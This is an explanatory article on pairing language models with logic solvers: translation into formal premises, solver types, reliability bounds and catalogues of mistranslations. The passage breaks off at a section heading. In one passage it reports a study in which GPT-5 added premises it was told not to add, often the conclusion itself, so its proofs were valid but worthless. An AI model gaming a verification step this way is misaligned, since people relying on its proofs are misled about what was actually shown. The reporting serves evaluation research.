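# Pairing language models with formal representations for reliability and auditability

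## What these pipelines are and why they are built

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Language models answer questions fluently, but they make mistakes in arithmetic and logic, and their wrong answers look much like right ones. Some systems therefore give the model the narrower task of restating the problem in a formal representation, which is a statement of facts, rules or goals in a language with exact syntax and meaning, such as logic, a program or a typed graph. A solver, which is a deterministic program, then derives consequences from that representation or searches for values that satisfy it. Researchers call the combination neurosymbolic because it joins a neural network to symbols that follow fixed rules. It appeals most where errors have serious consequences or where someone may later have to justify a decision, as in law, tax,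 medicine and software verification. The solver's reasoning is valid by design, but it is harder to establish how far anyone can trust the premises that the model gave it.

### A staff-leave rule, from text to answer

Suppose an employer's handbook contains this rule:

> Employees who have completed at least twelve months of service may take study leave. Employees under a final warning may not take it.

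Dana, an employee with fourteen months of service and no final warning, asks whether she may take study leave. The handbook, Dana's staff file and the question together make up the source text. In the translation step, a language model turns that text into a formal representation:

```
Rule 1   for every x:  Employee(x) and Months(x) >= 12
                       and not FinalWarning(x)  ->  MayTake(x)
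Rule 2   for every x:  Employee(x) and FinalWarning(x)  ->  not MayTake(x)
Fact 1   Employee(dana)
Fact 2   Months(dana) = 14
Fact 3   not FinalWarning(dana)
Query    MayTake(dana)
```

The third condition in Rule 1 comes from the handbook's second sentence, which limits the first. Without that condition, an employee with long service and a final warning would both have and lack the right to leave. The premises would then contradict each other, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every conclusion.

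The solver tests whether all five premises could hold while Dana may *not* take leave. If she may not, Rule 1 requires at least one of its three conditions to fail. Facts 1, 2 and 3 exclude each failure in turn. No possible situation is left, so the query follows, and a final step puts the result into words: "Yes, Dana may take study leave." The system can store the steps as a derivation record:

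| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employee(dana) | Fact 1 |
| 2 | Months(dana) = 14 | Fact 2 |
| 3 | 14 >= 12 | arithmetic on step 2 |
| 4 | not FinalWarning(dana) | Fact 3 |
| 5 | MayTake(dana) | Rule 1 with steps 1, 3 and 4 |

The solver proves only what follows from the stated rules and facts. If the staff file does not mention warnings, Fact 3 disappears and the solver can prove neither "may" nor "may not". The result is the same for an employee with eight months of service. Most people would infer "may not" from the handbook in that case, but neither sentence states it.

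*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), one of the first systems of this kind, calls the stages problem formulation, symbolic reasoning and result interpretation. The last stage is trivial when the answer is yes or no. It can also require a second use of the language model, for instance to turn a list of numbered vehicles into the sentence "the convertible is the oldest", which adds another place where errors can occur.

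### Entailment, soundness and the kinds of solver

A premise is a statement the solver takes as given. Facts are premises about particular things, and rules are premises with an if-then form. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion holds in every situation where the premises hold. They contradict it when they entail its opposite. If they do neither, the answer is "unknown".

A solver or proof checker is logically sound if everything it derives follows from its premises. Soundness does not ensure that the premises themselves are correct. If Dana's file recorded four months and the model wrote fourteen, a sound solver would still approve the leave. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes its guarantee conditional, stating that the solution is correct by construction if the formal facts and query match the original ones.

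Solvers differ in what they accept and what they return. Logic programming systems, such as Prolog and the Python-based Pyke, store facts and if-then rules. They chain forward, applying rules to known facts until nothing new appears, or backward, starting from the query and looking for rules that would establish it. Many such systems treat whatever they cannot prove as false, so they would treat the employee with eight months of service as ineligible. The employer may want that result, but it depends on a convention of the solver that is not in the handbook.

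First-order provers handle "every", "some" and negation more fully. Prover9, which Pan and colleagues use, rewrites the premises into a standard form and then applies resolution, which combines statements that conflict on one point until a contradiction appears or the search ends. Its result is true, false or unknown.

An SMT solver decides whether logical formulas over numbers, truth values and other types can all be true at once. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the solver is given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 over the integers and finds x = 2 and y = 1. To test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, a program gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion and checks that they cannot all be true, as in Dana's case above. The best-known SMT solver is Microsoft's Z3. Constraint solvers work similarly over finite lists of options, such as the possible positions of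 five books on a shelf.

Proof checkers, such as Lean and Isabelle, instead take a proof written by a person or another program and confirm that each step follows from what came before. Checking a proof is usually quick, even when finding it took years.

### The model translates and the solver derives

One argument for the design is that a language model can set up a problem and leave the solving to other software. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) observed that language models often break a word problem into the right steps but get the arithmetic wrong. They compared a model's written reasoning on two versions of the same questions, one with small numbers and one with large. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the wording was nearly identical, which suggests that the errors came from the arithmetic rather than from misreading the question. They therefore had the model write a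 short Python program and let the Python interpreter do the calculation. For a question about Olivia, who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program multiplies five by three and subtracts the result from 23.

Ye and colleagues divide problem-solving into parsing the text, planning a solution and executing the plan. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model does all three by writing out its reasoning step by step before answering. PAL moves execution to the interpreter, but the model still has to plan the solution. In SatLM, the model writes only the constraints, and the solver plans and executes the solution. Constraints tend to follow the wording of a problem more closely than solution steps do, so Ye and colleagues expect a model to make fewer mistakes in writing them. Pan and colleagues add that stating a problem should take about the same effort whether the answer requires one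 inference or five.

Language models can also make solvers easier to use. Modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, but Szeider (2026) points out in the tutorial slides *Neurosymbolic AI* that few people can write the formulas. Almost no one can write the constraints that define a "fair" timetable, for example, but anyone can describe one in words, and a language model can draft the constraints from that description.

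The argument depends on translation being easier than answering, which is not obvious. Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), who pair a language model with the prover Prover9 in *LINC*, say they do not know which task is harder. A translation has to state the common knowledge that a direct answer can rely on without stating. In one of their examples, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry has read *Walden*. The prover could not conclude that Harry had gained knowledge, because no premise stated that Harry was a person.

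Contract language raises the same difficulty. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports that language models scored higher than a solver partly because they relied on assumptions missing from the premises. The solver returned "neutral" in many of the cases the models marked as entailed. Whether the models did better depends on the task, since a benchmark may reward an obvious assumption that a court would want to see argued.

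### A representation that people can read, test and rerun

The other argument for these pipelines is that they leave behind a rule that people can check, test and reuse. Someone in the personnel department can compare Rule 1 with the handbook. Before anyone relies on the rule, a tester can run it on invented employees with eleven, twelve and thirteen months of service, with and without a warning. If the employer shortens the qualifying period to six months, someone can change one number in the rule and rerun last year's requests to see who is affected. People can also read a model's reasoning in ordinary language, but they cannot run it, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer is a separate question.

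None of this happens automatically. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (2023) says that when such pipelines use Pyke, its reasoning is invisible and it returns only a truth value. Ye and colleagues note that the solvers they consider can produce a proof on request, but the system's builder has to request and store it. The builder also has to store the formal representation, because a second run of the language model may translate the same sentence differently. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (2026), propose a minimum log: a fingerprint of the input, each formal artifact that passes between components, the solver's outcome and, if the system declined to answer, the reason.

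The two arguments support different properties. Reliability is how often a system answers correctly in actual use, and how consistently it abstains when it has no good basis for an answer. Auditability is how well someone outside the system can later establish which premises and steps produced a particular answer, and find the fault if the answer was wrong.

A system can be reliable without being auditable, and vice versa. A language model that answered leave questions correctly 99 times in 100 but stored only "yes" or "no" would be reliable, but an employee who got a wrong answer could challenge only the outcome, not the reasoning. A pipeline that translated "at least twelve months" as "more than twelve months" and kept a perfect derivation record would wrongly refuse every employee who applied at exactly twelve months, but an auditor could find out why by comparing the stored rule with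 the handbook. The record would not prevent the error, and it would help only if someone checked it.

### How reliable the whole can be

A simple bound connects the parts. Assume that the solver is logically sound, that the correct answer is the one the source text entails, and that the final wording is accurate. Call a translation faithful if it has no semantic errors, that is, if it says what the source text says. Whenever the translation is faithful and the solver finishes, the answer is then correct. Therefore:

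**P(correct) ≥ P(faithful translation) × P(solver finishes, given a faithful translation)**

If a model has a 0.90 chance of translating a question faithfully and the solver has a 0.98 chance of finishing, the model translates 900 of 1,000 questions faithfully. The solver answers 882 of those correctly and runs out of time on the other 18. Some of the 100 unfaithful translations will still lead to correct answers. If these are yes-or-no questions and half the answers happen to be correct, the system scores 932 out of 1,000.

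The proof covers 882 of those answers. The other 50 are luck, in the sense that the solver's guarantee does not account for them. Measured accuracy alone cannot separate the two groups. The pipeline that translates "at least twelve" as "more than twelve" still gives Dana the right answer, because fourteen satisfies both. Its score would fall in a month when many employees reached their first anniversary, with exactly twelve months.

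Halving the rate of unfaithful translations would raise the guaranteed share from 88.2% to 93.1%, while a solver that always finished would raise it to 90%. Longer texts are less likely to be translated faithfully throughout. If an answer depends on twenty statements and the model translates each one faithfully with a probability of 0.99, independently, all twenty are faithful only about 82% of the time.

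Papers rarely report how many translations are faithful, because measuring this means comparing each translation with its source. They usually report how many translations run and how many of those give the right answer. Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM on AR-LSAT, a set of 231 analytical questions from the US law school admission test. The translations by GPT-4, then a leading model, ran in 32.6% of cases, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the product, 19.56%, as Logic-LM's accuracy when it has to abstain after a failed translation. Under the assumptions above, at most 19.56% of the questions had a faithful translation that ran, because some of the right answers may have been lucky.

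Pan and colleagues' own headline figure for the same test is 43.04%. The difference comes from a fallback to the language model's chain-of-thought answer when the solver could not run the translation. More than half of the correct answers therefore had no solver derivation behind them. The figure without the fallback is the relevant one for judging what a pipeline guarantees. Changing how the system produces and selects translations can raise that figure. Ni and colleagues reach 78.43% this way, also with GPT-4 and without a fallback.

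### From expert systems to language-model pipelines

The idea of separating knowledge from the program that reasons over it is much older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing rules by hand. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, used several hundred such rules to advise on bacterial infections. The reasoning was explicit and could be displayed step by step. But writing the rules took a great deal of expert time, every exception needed another rule, and the whole set needed continual updating. Researchers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Szeider quotes the constraint researcher Eugene Freuder, who described the field's ambition in 1997 as "The user states the problem, the computer solves it," but stating the problem remained the difficult part.

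A later line of work brought logic into neural networks. Semantic loss adds a penalty during training when a network's outputs break a logical constraint. Logic Tensor Networks give each formula a degree of truth between zero and one and train the network to raise it. DeepProbLog lets a probabilistic logic program call a neural network, for instance to recognise two handwritten digits before a rule adds them. These methods helped networks learn from less data or respect known constraints. In most of them, people still wrote the logic by hand. Pan and colleagues also object that earlier methods often needed specialised modules or were difficult to train.

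Large language models made the first step easier because they could produce passable code and logic from a few examples in the prompt, without special training. PAL appeared in November 2022 and used Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, to write Python for word problems and similar puzzles. Logic-LM and SatLM followed in May 2023. Logic-LM chose among four formal languages, each with its own solver, and returned the solver's error messages to the model so it could repair translations that would not run. These messages expose syntax errors, but they don't catch a translation that runs and misrepresents the problem.

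SatLM used Z3 for all its tasks and could detect some semantic errors. It could abstain if the constraints contradicted each other or allowed several answers where the question called for one. A Python interpreter doesn't detect these errors, because it runs whatever program it receives. LINC, in October 2023, sampled ten translations of each problem, discarded those with syntax errors and took a majority vote among the results. Ni and colleagues' 2026 system still combines several translations, repair from error messages, checks for contradiction and ambiguity, and a vote.

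### Which systems count as neurosymbolic

The word is now used so loosely that it needs a definition. Mättas and colleagues set two conditions. A system must have an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations, such as rules, executable programs, constraints, proofs or a knowledge graph that can be queried. Those operations must also be used in training or in producing the answer, by constraining, checking or computing it.

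Logic-LM meets both conditions. Mättas and colleagues list it both as a system in which a symbolic tool executes what the network proposes and as a loop in which the network and the tool correct each other. PAL, LINC and SatLM also meet both conditions, as do networks trained with logical constraints, although those networks may leave no record of how an individual answer was derived.

Several familiar designs are not neurosymbolic pipelines. A chatbot that retrieves the leave policy and summarises it does not qualify, because nothing formal acts on the retrieved text. A model that writes "Dana has fourteen months of service, so she may take leave" does not qualify either, even if the sentence is sensible. An ordinary call to an outside tool counts only if the model produces a typed or executable artifact that an explicit operation then runs or checks. The classification depends on how a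 system works, not how accurate it is. A pipeline with a mistranslated leave rule still qualifies, and Mättas and colleagues warn that even a well-formed query or rule can support a wrong conclusion.

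## Translating text into a formal representation

Checking that a translation is faithful to the text is much harder than checking that it runs, and builders have made more progress against syntax errors than against semantic ones. Usually, the builder first chooses a target language, and then the builder or the model sets the vocabulary. Next, the model, after prompting or special training, writes the formulas, often under rules that block invalid syntax. If the solver rejects the result, the model uses the error message to repair it.

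### Choosing a target language

A formal language that can express more also gives the model more ways to make mistakes. Pan and colleagues' Logic-LM uses four languages, each for a different kind of problem. It sends simple chains of rules to Pyke, arguments that mix "every", "some" and "not" to Prover9, and ordering puzzles to a constraint solver. Questions from the law school admission test, such as one in which "Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios", go to Z3.

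Solvers also differ in notation. *A Closer Look at Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam et al., 2024) compares the input formats of Z3, Prover9 and Pyke. Z3 and Prover9 take formulas close to the textbook form of first-order logic, though Prover9 is sensitive to special characters. Pyke requires a simpler form that separates facts from rules. A model can therefore capture a sentence's content correctly and still fail on one solver because of a stray character, so a pipeline's score partly measures how well the model knows that solver's notation.

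Some systems let the language model choose the formal language. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) have a language model split the input into questions, label each one by the type of reasoning it needs, and send it to Pyke, Prover9, Z3 or the constraint solver MiniZinc. On a mixture of five datasets, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o picked the expected solver 98.0% of the time, and the openly available DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 99.3% of the time. Each dataset had its own template, which probably made the reasoning type easier to recognise. Accuracy with GPT-4o fell from 92.1% to 29.0% when the researchers assigned solvers at random. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached only 73.4% accuracy despite choosing solvers slightly better than GPT-4o, and Xu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the quality of its formulas.

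Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens (2025), in *VERUS-LM*, prefer one expressive language for everything, first-order logic extended with types, definitions and counting. In it, "At least three CDs are on sale" is a single expression that counts the CDs, whereas plain first-order logic needs three variables and three statements that they differ from one another. Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, wanted a language simple enough for a model on a laptop to write reliably. The version they tested covers only orderings, with statements such as "A comes before B" and "A is in position 3", so it could not state the staff-leave rule.

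### Fixing the vocabulary

The model also has to name the things and properties in the text. In VERUS-LM, it first lists the types, functions and predicates it will use, explains each in ordinary words, and then writes formulas with them. For the leave rule, the list would contain a type for employees, a function giving each employee's months of service, and predicates for whether an employee is under a final warning and whether they are allowed to take leave. The system does this once for a body of rules, before it sees any question, and reuses the result. Types let the solver reject some meaningless formulas, such as one with a warning where a number of months belongs.

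A poor choice of names can lose information even when each formula looks reasonable. Pan and colleagues describe a logic problem about the eastern wild turkey in which GPT-4 wrote `WildTurkey(eastern)`. This made "eastern" the name of a wild turkey, and the formula did not fit with later ones. Olausson and colleagues found a related fault in LINC. The model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, `NaziGermanPolitician`, so the prover could not conclude that the man was German.

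A vocabulary fixed in advance reduces such mismatches but may lack a concept that a later question needs. VERUS-LM lets the model add names when a question requires a new formula, so one concept can again end up with two names.

### Prompting, training and constrained output

The simplest way to get formulas from a model is to describe the target language in the prompt and show a few examples. Pan and colleagues used between one and five worked examples from each dataset, with every formula next to the sentence it translates. Callewaert and colleagues used general examples that don't appear in any of their test sets, because someone building a system for a new domain may have no worked examples from it.

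Small models often do not know the notation well enough for prompting to work. Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, scored 8.0% in the test by Xu and colleagues. They then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 5,000 samples with formalizations written by GPT-4o. Its score rose to 41.0%, still below the 48.7% it achieved by answering directly. Two Qwen models of similar size rose from 12.6% to 50.1% and from 26.2% to 59.6%. But on FOLIO, a set of short expert-written arguments whose conclusions are true, false or uncertain, the fine-tuned Qwen models still scored only 6.4% and 3.1%.

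Fine-tuning did much better in a more controlled setting. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 translated sentences, which raised its translation accuracy from 8.3% to 95.0%. The model received the predicates in advance, and the same program generated the training and test sentences. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn a notation and a stock of sentence patterns, but not that it could translate a document such as a staff handbook.

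Builders can also block invalid output while the model is writing. Language models write in small pieces, and grammar-constrained decoding removes any piece that would break the target grammar before the model chooses the next one. VERUS-LM derives such a grammar from the vocabulary, so the model can only enter values of the right type. With the grammar, a model of 3.8 billion parameters extracted simple facts about as well as a much larger one on most tasks. The grammar did not help when the question required a new formula. The small model led to a correct answer on 3 of 11 entailment questions, and the large one on 10.

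*NL2LOGIC* (2026) improves syntactic validity by having the model fill in the parts of a formula's syntax tree, which a program then assembles. With Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, 92% of the output on FOLIO was syntactically correct, against 56% with grammar-constrained decoding. On LogicNLI, another set of logic problems, the figures were 94% and 25%. Some of the remaining failures came from fields the model left empty, such as a variable name.

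All these methods control form only. A rule with "more than twelve months" in place of "at least twelve" is just as grammatical.

### Running the translation and repairing it

Typical syntax errors include unmatched brackets, unfinished formulas and logical symbols that the solver does not recognise. The most common error in LINC was using a name inconsistently. For example, the model might write `Summer(July4)`, where "Summer" is a property, and then `Loves(Alex, Summer)`, where it is an object.

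Logic-LM and VERUS-LM both use a repair loop when the solver rejects a translation. They send the model its faulty output, the error message and examples of common mistakes with their fixes, and the model tries again until the translation runs or the attempts are used up. Pan and colleagues found that repair raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran on the law-school questions by 7.2 percentage points, to 39.8%. Accuracy among the translations that ran hardly changed, at 58.8%. In VERUS-LM, syntax repair raised the share that ran by an average of 11.2 percentage points across five datasets, and accuracy among those translations also stayed about the same.

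Repair is still worth doing, because more running translations mean more right answers in total. But it leaves most semantic errors in place, because the error message is about the rules of the target language, not the content of the handbook. If a model has reversed a condition and also forgotten a bracket, the message leads it to add the bracket. If it has only reversed the condition, the solver produces no message and the repair loop never starts. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) states more generally that standard parsers and theorem provers cannot detect a wrong quantifier, operator or predicate, because the formula conforms to the syntax.

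VERUS-LM adds a check for contradictions, which exposes some semantic errors. If the translated rules cannot all be true together, the solver identifies a small set that conflicts and the model revises them. On the law-school questions, this raised the share of usable translations from 81.8% to 98.7%, but accuracy among them fell from 78.2% to 69.3%. Callewaert and colleagues explain that contradictions tend to arise where the text is hard to understand, so the model often replaces a contradictory translation with a consistent but wrong one. Overall accuracy still rose from 64.0% to 68.4%. The check cannot find errors that cause no contradiction, such as writing "eleven months" for "twelve".

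Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, tested repair on semantic errors. They took 500 well-formed translations, produced by small models, that matched no grammatical reading of their source sentences, and gave the model up to three attempts to fix each one. Asking it to try again repaired 4.8%. Naming the kind of fault, such as a wrong quantifier or a missing negation, raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model formulas for acceptable readings raised it to 62.6%, although by then the task was close to copying. Semantic repair therefore needs information about the source sentence that ordinary solver messages lack, and a later section covers ways to obtain it.

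A very small target language makes the problem easier. Ramírez and Alvarez require the model to quote the words behind each constraint. A program then compares the constraint with the quote and, for instance, swaps "A before B" if the quoted words clearly give the opposite order. On 120 ordering puzzles, a Qwen model of four billion parameters reached 27.5% accuracy when the program tidied only the syntax and 93.3% with these checks and repairs, without a second call to the model. A program can make these checks because puzzles express order in a limited number of ways. Handbooks and contracts vary far more, and even in this study the method did badly on some constraints with a different small model.

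### Four mistranslations that all run

Suppose the handbook has this leave rule: "Employees with at least twelve months of service may take study leave unless they are under a final warning." Dana has fourteen months of service and no warning, so Dana may take study leave. Ben has twenty months of service but is under a final warning, so he may not. Each fragment below replaces part of a faithful translation, and a solver accepts all of them.

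```
"Unless" reversed
   for every x: Employee(x) and Months(x) >= 12
                and FinalWarning(x)  ->  MayTake(x)
   for every x: Employee(x) and not FinalWarning(x)  ->  not MayTake(x)

Wrong quantifier scope
   (for every x: Employee(x) -> Months(x) >= 12 and not FinalWarning(x))
        ->  (for every x: Employee(x) -> MayTake(x))

Background fact left out
   StaffNurse(dana)            instead of   Employee(dana)

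One concept, two predicates
   FinalWrittenWarning(ben)    instead of   FinalWarning(ben)
```

The answers depend on the solver as well as on the mistake:

| Mistranslation | Employee | Right answer | First-order prover | Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unless" reversed | Dana | yes | no | no |
| Wrong quantifier scope | Dana | yes | unknown | no |
| Background fact left out | Dana | yes | unknown | no |
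| One concept, two predicates | Ben | no | unknown | yes |

With "unless" reversed, a final warning becomes a requirement for leave. Dana has no warning, so she is refused leave with a valid proof, while Ben would get leave. The scope error turns a rule about each employee into a rule that all employees may take leave if all of them qualify. Ben doesn't qualify because of his warning, so the rule can no longer be used to show that Dana may take leave.

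In the third case, the staff file calls Dana a staff nurse, and no premise states that a staff nurse is an employee. In the last case, the handbook mentions a "final warning" and Ben's file a "final written warning". The model gave each phrase its own predicate, and the rule never connects with the fact. Prolog finds no `FinalWarning` for Ben and grants the leave. (Standard Prolog stops with an error if a predicate has no definition at all, so this assumes that another employee's record uses `FinalWarning`.)

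Three of the four mistakes lose information, and the first-order prover then returns "unknown" rather than a wrong verdict. Olausson and colleagues saw the same pattern in LINC. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, the system returned "uncertain" for 57% of the problems. Its true or false answers were right 93% of the time, but it found only 60% of the true and false conclusions. They attribute this to translations often dropping information from the premises but rarely adding false information.

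Newer work suggests that models do sometimes add it. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort unfaithful translations into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mistranslation | wrong connective, negation, quantifier, scope, predicate, entity or argument order; an if-then rule turned round |
| Fabrication | a premise the text does not contain, or the conclusion itself stated as a premise |
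| Omission | a premise left out, or a condition dropped from a rule |
| Contradiction | two premises that cannot both be true |

In one study, researchers had GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, write formal premises for the proof checker Lean and then prove a conclusion without changing them. In 107 cases across 909 runs, GPT-5 added a premise anyway. Of the 105 additions the researchers examined, 59 stated the conclusion itself, which made the proof valid but worthless. Another 17 were common knowledge, and 13 had no basis.

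Premises that a model adds from common knowledge are hard to classify. Adding "every staff nurse is an employee" repairs the third mistranslation above, and VERUS-LM prompts the model for this kind of implicit knowledge. Kim and colleagues count such additions as unfaithful but acknowledge that they are more ambiguous than a copied conclusion. A practical compromise is to allow these premises but mark them as additions, so a reviewer can accept or reject each one.

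The scope of a quantifier can be ambiguous. "Every student read a book" may mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. For those sentences, comparing translations with a single reference formula will count some good translations as errors.

### Missing facts and the choice of solver

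The table of answers for Dana and Ben shows the effect of two conventions for handling unsettled statements. First-order logic leaves such a statement open (an open-world reading), while Prolog treats it as false (a closed-world reading). The conventions can give different answers even when the translation is faithful and the only problem is missing information in the file.

If Dana's file omits the length of service, a first-order prover returns "unknown" and Prolog returns "no". If the file instead has no entry about warnings, the prover still returns "unknown", but Prolog returns "yes" because it treats a missing warning as no warning. Under Prolog's closed-world reading, a missing condition leads to refusal and a missing exception leads to approval. This is reasonable if the employer keeps a complete register of warnings but risky if managers keep some in their own files, so someone who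 knows the records has to decide whether to use the closed-world reading.

The distinction also affects published scores. ProofWriter, a widely used set of generated logic problems, has an open-world and a closed-world version. Pan and colleagues and Olausson and colleagues used the open-world version, while Clark and Katz used the closed-world version, in which "unknown" is never a correct answer.

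Some systems imitate the open-world convention with a solver built for the closed-world one. VERUS-LM's solver needs a complete list of the members of each type, so Callewaert and colleagues add a member called "unknown" to every list. They concede that this is not theoretically correct, but the system scored 93.8% on open-world ProofWriter problems.

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) uses a reasoner designed for incomplete knowledge. Its benchmark contains 1,000 generated problems, each with a formal version and the label true, false or uncertain. The reasoner runs for 20 cycles, then receives the question and returns a number between 0 and 1. The benchmark counts 0.50 or more as true, 0.05 or less as false, and anything else, including no answer, as uncertain. So an "uncertain" result can mean that a fact is missing or that 20 cycles were too few.

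The benchmark also shows that a deterministic program can introduce a semantic error. Its compiler turns "if A, then B or C" into "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". A rule that employees on study leave receive either pay or a grant would become a rule that they receive both. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that this strengthens the original, and they keep only problems on which the reasoner gives the expected answer. This filter removes problems where the change makes the answer wrong, but a strengthened rule can remain in a problem whose answer does not depend on it. Gabriel and Wang do not report how accurately language models translate the problems.

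### How far better models have reduced the errors

Better models have nearly eliminated syntax errors on short texts. The reduction in semantic errors is real but harder to measure. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 38% of translations by the open model StarCoderPlus, 24% of those by GPT-3.5 and 13% of those by GPT-4. FOLIO allows a rough comparison with later systems:

| Study and model | Target language | Translations that ran | Right answers among those |
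|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-4 | first-order logic for Prover9 | 79.9%, or 85.8% after repair | 80.4%, or 79.9% after repair |
| Callewaert and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | extended first-order logic | 71.6%, or 89.2% after syntax repair | 80.8%, or 80.6% after syntax repair |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 | Lean | 98.2%, with repair | 85.3% |

The share of translations that failed to run fell from about one in seven to one in fifty, but the share of wrong answers among those that ran fell only from about 20% to 15%. The studies used somewhat different versions of FOLIO, and GPT-5 had to write the proof as well as the premises. Olausson and colleagues set aside 22 of the test's 204 problems as faulty, and Kim and colleagues found eight more in a revised version.

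The last column probably makes GPT-5's translations look worse than they are. By the study's figures, only about 3.5% of its answers were wrong verdicts of true or false. Another 11% were "uncertain" where the answer key had a definite answer, which can happen when a faithful translation lacks a proof. Kim and colleagues also had another language model judge 124 wrong verdicts from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and it rated 77% of the translations faithful. However, the judge missed an error in one problem, where DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

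Xu and colleagues found a similar shift when they sorted their system's failures. Invalid syntax was the main cause of failure with the open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, whereas most failures with GPT-4o were semantic. Their semantic category includes every failure that did not fit another category, including cases where the model misread the solver's output.

Rabern and colleagues measured translation separately from the final answer. Ten models each translated 600 sentences using predicates supplied in advance, and Z3 checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to the correct one. Of the 6,000 translations, 1,803 were wrong, and half of those were well formed, so about 15% of all translations would have run despite having the wrong meaning. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model trained to reason at length before answering, translated 95.3% of the sentences correctly. Replacing English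 nouns and verbs with nonsense words lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 70.7% to 69.2%, so the models were not relying much on familiar meanings.

If each sentence has a 95.3% chance of being translated faithfully and errors are independent, a twenty-sentence text has about a 38% chance of being translated faithfully throughout. Longer sentences are harder to translate. Clark and Katz had three small models translate sentences containing seven to ten predicates. Of 3,000 translations, 1,712 were well formed, and only 692 of those matched the reference.

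Evidence on less controlled text is thinner. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying AI agents' plans, found no study that reports a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. In mathematics, *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined statements that seven systems had translated into Lean. Of 145 translations that compiled but failed a check of their meaning, reviewers classed 132 as genuine translation errors. Some were statements that are true regardless of the mathematics they were meant to express. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, had only three rejected translations, one of them a genuine error. The reviewers did not examine translations that passed the check, so the error counts are minimums.

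## What a solver adds to the model, and what it costs to run

A solver helps most when a problem has very many possible answers and all of its rules are stated. It helps less, and can lower accuracy, when the answer depends on information the text doesn't state. Most of the running cost comes from the language model that writes the translation. The solver usually needs only milliseconds, although some questions can keep it searching indefinitely.

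### How a solver searches a logic grid

In a logic-grid puzzle, also called a zebra puzzle, clues determine who lives in which house and what else is true of each person. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, give their models an example in which Arnold, Peter and Eric live in houses 1 to 3, numbered from left to right. Each has a different lunch (spaghetti, pizza or grilled cheese) and a different favourite colour (red, yellow or white). There are five clues:

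1. The people who like red and yellow are neighbours.
2. The spaghetti eater likes yellow.
3. The pizza eater lives next to the person who likes red.
4. Peter lives directly to the left of the spaghetti eater.
5. Eric eats spaghetti.

Three names can fill three houses in 3! = 6 ways, and so can three lunches and three colours. That makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements. In general, N houses with M properties allow (N!)^M arrangements. (He and Wang print N! × M, which would give only 18 here.)

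A backtracking solver doesn't test all 216. It tries one value, works out what the clues then require, and undoes the choice when it meets a conflict:

```
Eric in 1       Peter would need house 0                        conflict
Eric in 2       Peter in 1, Arnold in 3, spaghetti and yellow in 2
    red in 1    pizza would need house 2, which has spaghetti   conflict
    red in 3    pizza would need house 2, which has spaghetti   conflict
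Eric in 3       Peter in 2, Arnold in 1, spaghetti and yellow in 3
    red in 2    white and pizza in 1, grilled cheese in 2       solution
```

Each position for Eric covers 72 arrangements, so the first conflict removes a third of the total at once. The solver also shows that the solution is unique, because every other branch fails.

Pruning matters more as puzzles grow. Six houses with six properties allow about 1.4 × 10^17 arrangements, and a computer testing a billion a second would need more than four years to check them all. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test set, whose largest puzzles have eight houses and ten properties, or about 10^46 arrangements.

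A language model can do the same search in text, but it has to write down every trial and keep track of which ones failed. He and Wang noticed that models tended to apply one clue after another instead of trying a value and backtracking.

### How a solver tests whether a conclusion follows

Dana's request for study leave called for a proof instead of an arrangement, but the solver searches in much the same way. It looks for a situation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If the premises entail the conclusion, no such situation exists. Conversely, if none exists, every situation that satisfies the premises also satisfies the conclusion. Therefore:

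**The premises entail C exactly when the premises and "not C" cannot all hold together.**

Dana's complete file and the rule ruled out any situation in which she had no right to leave, so that right followed. If the file doesn't mention warnings, the solver can satisfy the rule by assuming that Dana has a warning. This counterexample shows that the conclusion doesn't follow and which fact the personnel department should look up.

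A single test cannot separate "no" from "unknown", so a program also tests the premises together with the conclusion itself:

| Premises with C denied | Premises with C asserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cannot hold together | can hold together | C follows |
| can hold together | cannot hold together | the opposite of C follows |
| can hold together | can hold together | unknown |
| cannot hold together | cannot hold together | the premises contradict each other |

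A program that ran only the first test would also report "C follows" in the last row, so a contradictory handbook would seem to permit anything.

### Where a solver helped GPT-4o and where it did harm

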